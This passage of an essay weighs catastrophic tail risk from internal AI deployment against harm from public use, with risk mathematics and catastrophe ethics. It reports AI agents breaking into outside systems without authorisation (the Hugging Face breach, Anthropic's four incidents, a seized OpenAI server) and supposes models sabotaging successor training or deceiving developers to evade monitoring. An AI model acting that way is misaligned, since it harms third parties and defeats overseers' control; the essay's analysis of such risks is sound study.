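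The premise is weaker for damage from models that act against the wishes of the people running them. In the best-documented public misuse cases, a person chose the victim and the model helped, whereas nobody wanted the attacks at Hugging Face or in Anthropic's four incidents. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Customers' agents also misbehave, but the most serious published cases of this kind come from inside the companies, despite far fewer hours of use.

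The public record could also change quickly, because companies began looking hard for such incidents only in July 2026. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four break-ins, which gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Similar access to records of routine internal use at more than one company would test the premise much better than another year of voluntary disclosures.

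## Tail risk and the limits of past harm as evidence

Most harm so far has come from public use. But past harm is a poor guide to *tail risk*, the risk of rare, extremely severe outcomes, because a short record usually contains none. The researchers who worry most about internal deployment are mainly concerned about tail risk, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against their view.

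### Risk as a curve

In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. An analyst lists every scenario $s_i$ with its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the complete list is the risk:

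$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

The list becomes a curve once the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity. For each size of harm $x$, let $F(x)$ be the yearly frequency of events that do more harm than $x$. The curve slopes downwards, because events that kill more than a thousand people are rarer than events that kill more than ten. The area under it is the expected yearly harm:

$$H = \int_0^\infty F(x)\,dx$$

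In the earlier hypothetical case, public use kills exactly 1,000 people a year, one at a time, and internal deployment has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing ten million. On a graph of how many events a year kill at least a given number of people, the public curve starts at 1,000 and drops to zero beyond a single death, while the internal curve stays at 0.001 out to ten million deaths. The area under each curve is the expected toll, which is 1,000 deaths a year for public use and 10,000 for internal deployment. But a few years of records would show only the left-hand edge of the graph, where the public curve is a million times higher.

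Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to express a risk. One curve was not enough either when the frequencies were uncertain, so they proposed a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence. To answer the objection that no list of scenarios is complete, they added a category for everything the analyst has not thought of. That category is probably large for AI. Before July 2026, few people would have listed a group of agents attacking Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

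### How much 200 incidents can miss

The *Pareto distribution* is a standard model for quantities in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest, such as personal fortunes. If the smallest incident has size $x_{\min}$, the probability that an incident exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the chance that an incident is more than 1,000 times the minimum size is $1000^{-1.1}$, or about 1 in 2,000. The share of all expected harm that comes from those incidents is $1000^{-0.1}$, or about 50 per cent. In other words, one incident in 2,000 does half the damage. The chance that a record of 200 incidents contains none of them is

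$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{200} \approx 0.90$$

A researcher with such a record would typically see incidents averaging about 5.5 times the minimum size, but the true average is 11 times. The researcher would need about 4,600 incidents to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the giant incidents.

The result depends heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent | Incidents over 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of expected harm | Chance that 200 incidents include none |
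| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 99.98% |

With an exponent of 2, the record still misses the giant incidents, but hardly any harm comes from them, so the omission does not matter. The record misleads only when the tail is heavy. (A cap on the largest possible harm also helps, though not much. If the smallest incident kills one person and the largest kills everyone alive, the 50 per cent falls to 44.)

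Some relevant kinds of harm have heavy tails. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data a breach exposes. With an exponent below 1, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of a breach. For deaths in terrorist attacks, Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch (2007) found an exponent of about 1.4.

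Nobody knows the exponent for AI incidents. The public record contains five serious break-ins by models that their own developers were testing: the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four. If those came from the distribution with exponent 1.1, there would be a 99.75 per cent chance that none of them was one of the giants. Public misuse may have a heavy tail too, so this is a reason to distrust the records for both public and internal deployment. It matters more for internal deployment, where the record is almost empty.

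### No catastrophe so far

A record without harm is still some evidence of safety, and statisticians can estimate how much. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the "rule of three": if an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial is below about $3/n$.

Companies have used frontier models internally for about four years without a catastrophe. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only yearly probabilities of catastrophe above 53 per cent ($1 - 0.05^{1/4}$). Ruling out a probability above 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Counting agent-hours instead of years doesn't help. The larger number of trials gives a much lower limit per hour, but multiplying it by the number of agent-hours in a year gives roughly the same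 yearly figure.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. But companies replace their models every few months, and a year without serious harm from a weaker model is little evidence that a stronger one is safe.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and based some of its confidence on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. In May, when assessing whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, METR (2026) cited the lack of public reports of the model doing so in any important field. This seems reasonable for the question METR was asking, because if a public model has dangerous abilities that its developer missed, a very large number of users will probably find some of them. But nobody outside the company is looking at a model that only its staff can use, so a lack of reported problems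 with that model is much weaker evidence.

### The break-even probability

If the record cannot supply the probability of a catastrophe, one can at least calculate how high it would have to be to change the ranking. Let $D$ be the yearly attributable deaths from ordinary public use, and $N$ the number of deaths in a catastrophe that starts inside a company. The catastrophe's expected toll is $pN$ a year. Setting this equal to $D$ gives the *break-even probability*:

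$$p = \frac{D}{N}$$

If public use causes 1,000 attributable deaths a year, a catastrophe that kills a million people would cause as many expected deaths at a probability of 0.1 per cent a year. For a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people alive, the break-even probability is about 1 in 8 million a year. The figure of 1,000 is only a working assumption, since the earlier range for ChatGPT's net effect on suicides ran from a few thousand fewer to a few thousand more.

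| Yearly deaths from public use | Catastrophe kills 100,000 | Kills 1 million | Kills 100 million | Kills everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 82 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 820,000 |

Other harms can be included in $D$ by converting them into an equivalent number of deaths. At $10 million per death, close to the values US agencies use, $10 billion a year in losses from AI-assisted crime would add 1,000 deaths. If chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause, $D$ could be zero or negative, and then any positive probability of an internal catastrophe would be enough.

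The assumed death toll of the catastrophe affects the threshold more than errors in $D$ do. A tenfold error in $D$ changes the threshold by a factor of ten, while assuming that the catastrophe kills everyone rather than a million people changes it by a factor of 8,200. Someone who estimates the yearly chance of an internal catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 should rank internal deployment as riskier only if the catastrophe would kill more than 100 million people.

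There is a hole in this calculation, and a defender of the argument from scale should point it out. Public deployment can cause catastrophes too. If $p_{\text{int}}$ and $p_{\text{pub}}$ are the yearly probabilities that a catastrophe of size $N$ starts in each way, and internal deployment causes almost no ordinary deaths, the condition is

$$p_{\text{int}} - p_{\text{pub}} > \frac{D}{N}$$

When a catastrophe needs only a malicious person and a capable model, $p_{\text{pub}}$ may well be larger than $p_{\text{int}}$, because a billion users include more malicious people than any company's staff does. If so, no value of $N$ would make internal deployment the riskier one. When the catastrophe needs access to the developer's training systems, or a model acting against its developer's wishes with few safeguards around it, $p_{\text{int}}$ is probably larger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August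 2026) took this view of misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. For most of the kinds of misalignment it considered, it argued that catastrophic harm was less likely to come from external use than from internal use.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 4,000 times the break-even probability of 1 in 8 million a year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. If only a tenth of those outcomes would kill everyone, internal deployment would still need to add only about 1 in 400 of the remaining probability, beyond what public deployment adds, to reverse the ranking.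 The respondents were guessing, but a person who thinks extinction from AI is a real possibility will find it hard to defend an internal share as low as 1 in 8 million a year.

### How a few people could do so much damage

Most harm is roughly proportional to the effort behind it. A burglar, for example, can rob only one house at a time. Harm can grow out of proportion to effort when its cause copies itself, as a pathogen or computer worm does, or when many systems share a weakness, so that one discovery can expose all of them.

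Lack of skill used to limit attacks with pathogens, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows. It had money, trained scientists and the intention to kill on a large scale. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. A sufficiently capable model could supply the skill Aum lacked. An employee with a "helpful-only" version, which has no filters to get around, would need fewer accomplices than Aum had. A customer could get the same help from a public model after defeating its filters.

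Cyberattacks are a worry because they can hit shared infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the two companies and more than 100 others warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The companies were mainly concerned that such abilities were becoming cheap for attackers in general, which is a risk from wide access. But a few people get the strongest abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and planned to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

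Agents could start such an event without any malicious person, and without any employee doing anything unusual. In the scenario usually described, models doing a company's AI research tamper with the training of their successor, and the company then runs huge numbers of copies of it.

Each of these routes has many steps, so it is reasonable to doubt that an attempt would complete them all. Suppose a route has five independent steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The whole route then succeeds once in 100,000 tries. But the steps probably aren't independent, because a more capable model is better at all of them. If each step's chance rises to 50 per cent, the route succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, roughly 3,000 times as often. A risk of this kind can be negligible for years and then stop being negligible within a model generation or two.

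### The cryptography discovery

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so replacing the code won't remove them. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models.

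This is the clearest real case so far of concentrated capability. Very few people had access to the models, but much of the world's online population could be exposed through reliance on the systems at risk, depending on which algorithms are involved. A count of realized harm would have been zero both before and after the announcement.

It is harder to judge how dangerous the findings are. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that the US standards agency NIST designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is near. But the companies have brought forward their own move to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic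 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a notice it issued with two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

The first signs of broken encryption would probably be theft and espionage, so even a bad outcome might involve few deaths. The case is better evidence that a few people can hold the means to affect many others than it is of how likely mass death is.

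An earlier result suggests how few people it takes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. The paper also describes a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use.

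The discoveries also count in favour of internal testing. If the companies had released the same models without checking their cryptographic abilities, customers might have found the weaknesses first, and some would have kept quiet. The companies also pointed out that others besides American developers are doing this research, so the knowledge may not stay concentrated for long.

### How likely is a catastrophe now?

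The best public evidence on the current probability comes from Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them. The August report covered models up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic's most capable model at that date was used only internally and was slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its view of risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after finding that a gap in one of its automatic filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. This second revision mostly concerns misuse, so it also bears on public deployment.

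In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

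Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR's other reviews also agreed with the conclusion but doubted the evidence. In May, METR accepted that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report could not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access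 for that assessment, but outsiders can't check most of what it saw. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

These verdicts probably can't settle the comparison, because "low" doesn't specify a probability. If it means 1 per cent a year, it is ten times the break-even probability for a catastrophe that kills a million people. If it means one in a million, it is a thousandth of that figure, but still eight times the break-even probability for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Two people could both agree with METR and disagree about which kind of deployment carries the higher stakes.

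METR's reason for agreeing is also short-lived, because an estimate based on models' limited capability has to be redone whenever capability improves. Anthropic has released stronger models since July. It also lists the possibility that the relevant abilities will change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

The obvious objection is that the tail probabilities are invented. Hospital records and court cases document harm from public deployment, while a figure like 1 in 2,000 a year for an AI catastrophe summarises opinions. On this view, multiplying an invented probability by eight billion people gives a large but equally invented number.

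Ajeya Cotra, whose work includes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), with no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. She thinks the risk is hard to bound with confidence even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly produce something far more powerful. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own judgments.

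However, leaving the tail out of the sum sets its probability at zero, which is also a guess, and a less plausible one than most. The objection is a good reason to distrust any precise ranking, including the one that puts public deployment ahead.

The economist Martin Weitzman made the most influential argument about unknown tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose the thing at risk is people's income, and its percentage changes follow a bell curve whose width nobody knows. People have to estimate the width from $n$ past observations. Because the width might be greater than it looks, the right distribution for the next change has a fatter tail than a bell curve, and the probability density of a fall of size $y$ shrinks only about as fast as $y^{-n}$. Meanwhile, income becomes more valuable as people get poorer, and on a common assumption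 the value of an extra dollar grows like $e^{\eta y}$, where $\eta$ measures how quickly this happens. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future therefore contains the integral

$$\int^{\infty} e^{\eta y}\, y^{-n}\,dy = \infty$$

An exponential outgrows any power of $y$, so the integral is infinite however large $n$ is, even though more data make the tail thinner. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". Under its assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost anything now to protect itself against the worst cases. He recognised that limiting the possible loss makes the integral finite, but the answer then depends on the limit chosen, and past data provide little evidence about where to set it.

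William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but that his theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck argued that a distribution with thin tails can justify as much spending on prevention as one with fat tails.

The criticisms of the infinite result are correct. Deaths from AI have an upper limit, at least if one counts only people now alive, and the break-even probability is an ordinary number for every $N$. But Weitzman is still right that when data are scarce, the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the Pareto example, the standard error of an exponent estimated from $n$ incidents is about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for an exponent of 1.1 and five incidents. With an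 exponent of 1.1, an incident a million times the minimum size happens once in 4 million incidents. With an exponent one standard error higher, 1.6, it happens once in 4 billion. Five incidents therefore can't distinguish between two tail probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand. The tail of public misuse is unknown too, so this uncertainty doesn't favour either side.

### Near misses

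Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar problem, because there have been too few damaged reactor cores to estimate their frequency directly. For each serious malfunction, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability $q_i$ that core damage would have followed, given what had already failed and the chance that the remaining protections would fail too. Adding these up over $T$ years gives an estimated yearly frequency:

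$$\lambda \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i$$

In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. There had been no large leak, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

By this method, assuming the five known break-ins happened in about a year, internal deployment reaches the break-even probability for a million deaths if each break-in had, on average, a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing that many. That seems too high for these incidents. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and much more would have had to happen for stolen credentials to lead to a million deaths. For a stronger model with a more harmful aim, 1 in 5,000 might be too low.

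The number of near misses is also uncertain. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests with the same misconfigured environment, so they may be closer to one failure than to four, and that failure is fixable. But adding the nine runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during AISI's tests would raise the total from five to fourteen and lower the required chance per incident to 1 in 14,000. The most worrying scenarios might also produce no near misses, because a model capable of deceiving its developer would have reason to avoid small, visible misbehaviour.

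Organisations also tend to learn the wrong lesson from near misses. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), found that people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because they saw a lucky escape as a success. OpenAI may be an example, since it resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its servers, although its staff may not have understood what had happened.

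Near misses are most useful as evidence about individual steps in a chain of events. Before 2026, there were only opinions about whether a model under test would break into outside systems that nobody had told it to attack. Measured rates now range from about one run in 23,500 at Anthropic to 9 in 43 at AISI, which counted a broader set of actions. There is still no such record for later steps, such as staying undetected for months or causing irreversible harm. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed within days.

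## Expected harm or worst cases: which measure of stakes is right

The fourth premise of the argument from scale is that total expected harm is the right measure of stakes. This premise is about how to value harms, so a hypothetical case is more useful for testing it than records of past harm. Suppose one technology kills exactly 1,000 people every year in 1,000 separate incidents, while another has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people at once and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. If the second is worse, stakes depend on more than expected deaths, and someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

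### Why the two might be equally bad

If everyone alive is equally likely to be a victim, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 8.2 million a year with either technology, about the risk of driving ten miles in the United States. For their own survival, nobody has a reason to prefer one technology to the other, and it is hard to see why a government should have a preference that none of its citizens has.

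Standard cost-benefit analysis follows this reasoning. Agencies multiply the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per death, so it makes no difference whether the deaths happen together. In their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call such methods catastrophe neutral. Neutrality also saves the most lives on average. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent either 1,000 scattered deaths or 600 expected deaths from rare disasters. If it counts disaster deaths double, it will choose to prevent the disasters and save 400 fewer lives on average.

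Averages are a good guide in road safety because thousands of crashes happen every year. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 will probably not happen in a given person's lifetime, so there are too few cases for good and bad luck to even out. Governments face many such risks, from dam failures to pandemics, and luck may partly even out across them. But it could not even out after extinction, because there would be no later cases.

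Deaths that happen together can also affect survivors differently from deaths that happen separately. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, almost nobody risks being left to grieve. By contrast, the US president and vice-president fly separately because losing both at once would be worse for the country than losing either one.

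A million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and bring down a government. A careful analyst would include these further harms in the severity term of the expected-harm formula. A defender of the fourth premise can therefore agree that the catastrophe in the example is probably worse than a million separate deaths, because it does more damage. The dispute is whether a catastrophe deserves extra weight after the analyst has counted all its consequences.

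### Counting large accidents extra

People who give it extra weight are *catastrophe averse*. Given the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the technology whose yearly toll varies less. Dutch policy on hazardous industry is the best-known example. For a single installation, the yearly probability of an accident that kills $n$ or more people should stay below

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{n^2}$$

An accident that kills ten people may therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred at most once in ten million years. An accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer. Under the neutral rule, which has $n$ instead of $n^2$ in the formula, it would only have to be ten times rarer. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* attributes the steeper line to public aversion to large death tolls. The Danish EPA (2009) found that European practice had converged on the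 same slope.

The Netherlands has since loosened the rule. Its new planning law no longer prescribes the curve, according to NIPV's factsheet *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), but authorities must still take into account the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Some authorities, including the province of South Holland, have kept the curve (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, 2024).

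Squaring the death toll makes the catastrophe in the example a million times as bad as the scattered deaths, with a score of $0.001 \times (10^6)^2 = 10^9$ against $1{,}000 \times 1^2 = 1{,}000$. The Dutch wrote the rule for chemical plants near houses, not for disasters of that size, but the formula doesn't show where it stops making sense. Rheinberger and Treich also object that such limits have little theoretical basis. They cite a proof by Evans and Verlander that using one amounts to judging an activity only by the point where its risk curve comes closest to the line, or goes furthest above it, so a company could halve every other kind of accident without improving its result.

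Public opinion also gives little support for putting extra weight on large accidents. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20 per cent thought so, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. In most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review, people preferred preventing frequent small accidents to preventing rare large ones. Rheinberger's study of road accidents found that people weighted an accident by roughly its death toll to the power of 0.84, so ten times the deaths counted as only about seven times as bad.

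There are exceptions, such as a study of nuclear power in which people focused on the size of the worst accident. The surveys are also hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. Wording alone can reverse the answers. When Tversky and Kahneman described two responses to an epidemic in terms of deaths, 78 per cent of people chose the gamble over the certain death toll, but 72 per cent chose certainty when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. Surveys like these are weak evidence for either a square or a power of 0.84.

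### The conflict with fairness

*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that aversion to catastrophe conflicts with spreading risk fairly.

Suppose two people face one of two arrangements. In the first, one of them will certainly die and the other is safe. In the second, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The expected toll is one death either way. Most people would call the second fairer, but it has a 25 per cent chance of killing both people, which is impossible in the first.

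The same thing happens whenever one person is at greater risk than another. Suppose their chances of dying are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $p_1$ the larger, and a policy moves a small amount of risk $\delta$ from the first to the second. If the risks are independent, the chance that both die becomes

$$(p_1-\delta)(p_2+\delta) = p_1p_2 + \delta\,(p_1-p_2-\delta)$$

The last term is positive as long as the transfer narrows the gap without reversing it. The chance that both die and the chance that neither dies therefore rise by the same amount, while the expected death toll stays the same. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) proves this for any number of people. Anyone who always prefers the fairer spread of risk must therefore accept more variable death tolls, contrary to catastrophe aversion.

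People seem torn between expected harm and worst cases as measures of stakes. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and a 1 per cent risk of death for each member, and 100 of them chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk.

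But Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. In one example from Bernard and colleagues, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy then gives each of them a risk of 3/8. The chance that both die can then be 0, 1/8 or 3/8, depending on how their deaths are linked. Risk can therefore be fair with no chance of catastrophe if one person's death rules out the other's.

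A billion people talk to a handful of AI models, so one bad update reaches all of a model's users in the same week. Harm from public deployment is therefore less scattered than the 1,000 separate incidents in the example. Fairness also counts against public deployment. If all 1,000 deaths fell on a million especially vulnerable users, each would face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying every year, compared with 1 in 8.2 million for a catastrophe that could strike anyone on Earth. Someone who cares mainly about sharing risk fairly may worry more about public deployment, while someone who especially fears mass death worries more about internal deployment.

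### What an accident signals

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected scoring accidents by their death tolls, whatever the exponent, and argued that an accident matters largely as a signal of future trouble. A bus crash kills people in a way everyone already understands. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it changed what people believed about reactors and led to years of expensive new safety rules.

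On this view, the Hugging Face breach mattered more than a theft of private code normally would, because it showed that agents under test might attack a real company. Investigators would have learned much less from another dating-app fraud with 25,000 victims, even though it would have hurt far more people.

This is a good argument against ranking deployments by past deaths, but a weaker one against expected harm. If an accident shows that worse ones are more likely than people thought, an analyst can raise their estimated probability. The rest of the signal is public reaction, which can be badly out of proportion and depends on publicity. People could not react to the false murder tip in Philadelphia until Anthropic disclosed it. A company that hides its accidents would therefore seem to have lower stakes than one that reports them.

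### Precaution and extra weight for bad outcomes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended extra precaution against catastrophes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He compared three problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first. He argued that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200. He also feared that governments would do the reverse, since people tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

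Part of his argument concerns knock-on harms, which a full count of expected harm already includes. The rest resembles the case for buying insurance. People pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average, and they don't regret it if their house never burns down. By the same reasoning, a society may accept a higher expected loss to avoid ruin.

Sunstein also criticized the strongest form of precaution, because there are usually risks on every side. Keeping a strong model from the public might prevent misuse, but it might also leave hospitals without a tool for finding their own security flaws while the developer kept using it. A precautionary rule has to compare the catastrophes on both sides rather than simply forbid one option.

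The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a more exact version of the premium in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Ordinary expected value starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. Buchak lets people first transform those probabilities with a function $r$. With a worst outcome $w$ and a better outcome $b$ that has probability $q$, the value of a gamble is

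$$w + r(q)\,(b - w)$$

If $r(q) = q$, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use $r(q) = q^2$, which shrinks the credit for good outcomes that are not certain. In the catastrophe, $w$ is a million deaths, $b$ is none and $q$ is 0.999:

$$-1{,}000{,}000 + 0.999^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx -1{,}999$$

The catastrophe is then as bad as about 1,999 certain deaths, or about twice as bad as the scattered deaths. A more cautious function, $q^{10}$, would make it about ten times as bad. Both adjustments are far smaller than the factor of a million from the Dutch rule. In a later paper, *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argued that someone choosing for strangers should assume those strangers are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That would apply to a company whose experiments could affect people who have never heard of it.

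Critics object that Buchak's theory violates a basic principle of decision theory, that an outcome should not affect a choice if it is the same whatever one chooses. Under her rule, the ranking of two AI policies could depend on the chance of an asteroid strike, which neither policy affects. Richard Pettigrew also argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024) that if the worst possible future is one of vast and lasting suffering rather than extinction, giving extra weight to the worst case can make extinction look like the safer option.

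### Irreversible losses and future people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would also prevent everything that later generations might have done. He thought most people would judge the difference between peace and the first war to be bigger.

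Counting future people greatly increases the estimated harm of extinction. About 130 million babies are born every year. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at that rate, extinction would prevent about 130 trillion lives, roughly 16,000 times the number of people alive now. Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction at $336 quadrillion by valuing each of 12 billion lives at $28 million. Rheinberger and Treich note that others, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think that figure is far too small.

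The main objection is that people who are never born are not harmed, because nobody is there to suffer the loss. Many philosophers accept some version of this view, which would reduce the loss from extinction to the 8.2 billion people now alive and their unfinished projects. Even if future lives count, the figure of 130 trillion depends on how long humanity would last, which nobody knows.

Some irreversible losses involve few deaths. If a small group used an internal model to take permanent control of a government, or if people lost control of AI systems and could not regain it, the death toll might be close to zero. Counting deaths would seriously understate the harm in both cases. Apollo Research concentrated on these two scenarios, which is one reason its account of the stakes differs so much from one based on chatbot deaths. Irreversibility matters for public deployment too, since a company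 that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them.

### Whether mild harms add up

The argument from scale gains a lot from adding up small harms. Suppose that chatbots make 100 million regular users slightly lonelier, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 per cent of a healthy year, or about nine hours. The total loss is 100,000 healthy years. If an average death costs 40 healthy years, this equals 2,500 deaths, more than the 1,000 in the working assumption for public use. (The 0.1 per cent is invented.)

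T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known argument against such sums in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones, a technician, is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. The station could free him at once by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon argued that it should do so however many viewers would be annoyed, because no single viewer has a complaint close to as strong as Jones's. On this view, the harm of 100 million slightly lonelier evenings can't outweigh the harm of one suicide.

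Before Scanlon's book appeared, Alastair Norcross challenged the same intuition in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that people make such trades all the time. A much lower speed limit would save many lives on American highways, but drivers reject it for convenience. Some philosophers take a middle position, that smaller harms can add up against a grave one only if they are serious enough to be comparable. On that view, psychosis and the public humiliation of Grok's victims would count against deaths, but mild loneliness would not.

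Small risks of death are different because they lead to real deaths, as with Rose's large groups at low risk. TU Delft gives the example of a faulty car with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. A thousand such cars would cause about one death a century, and ten million would cause about 100 a year.

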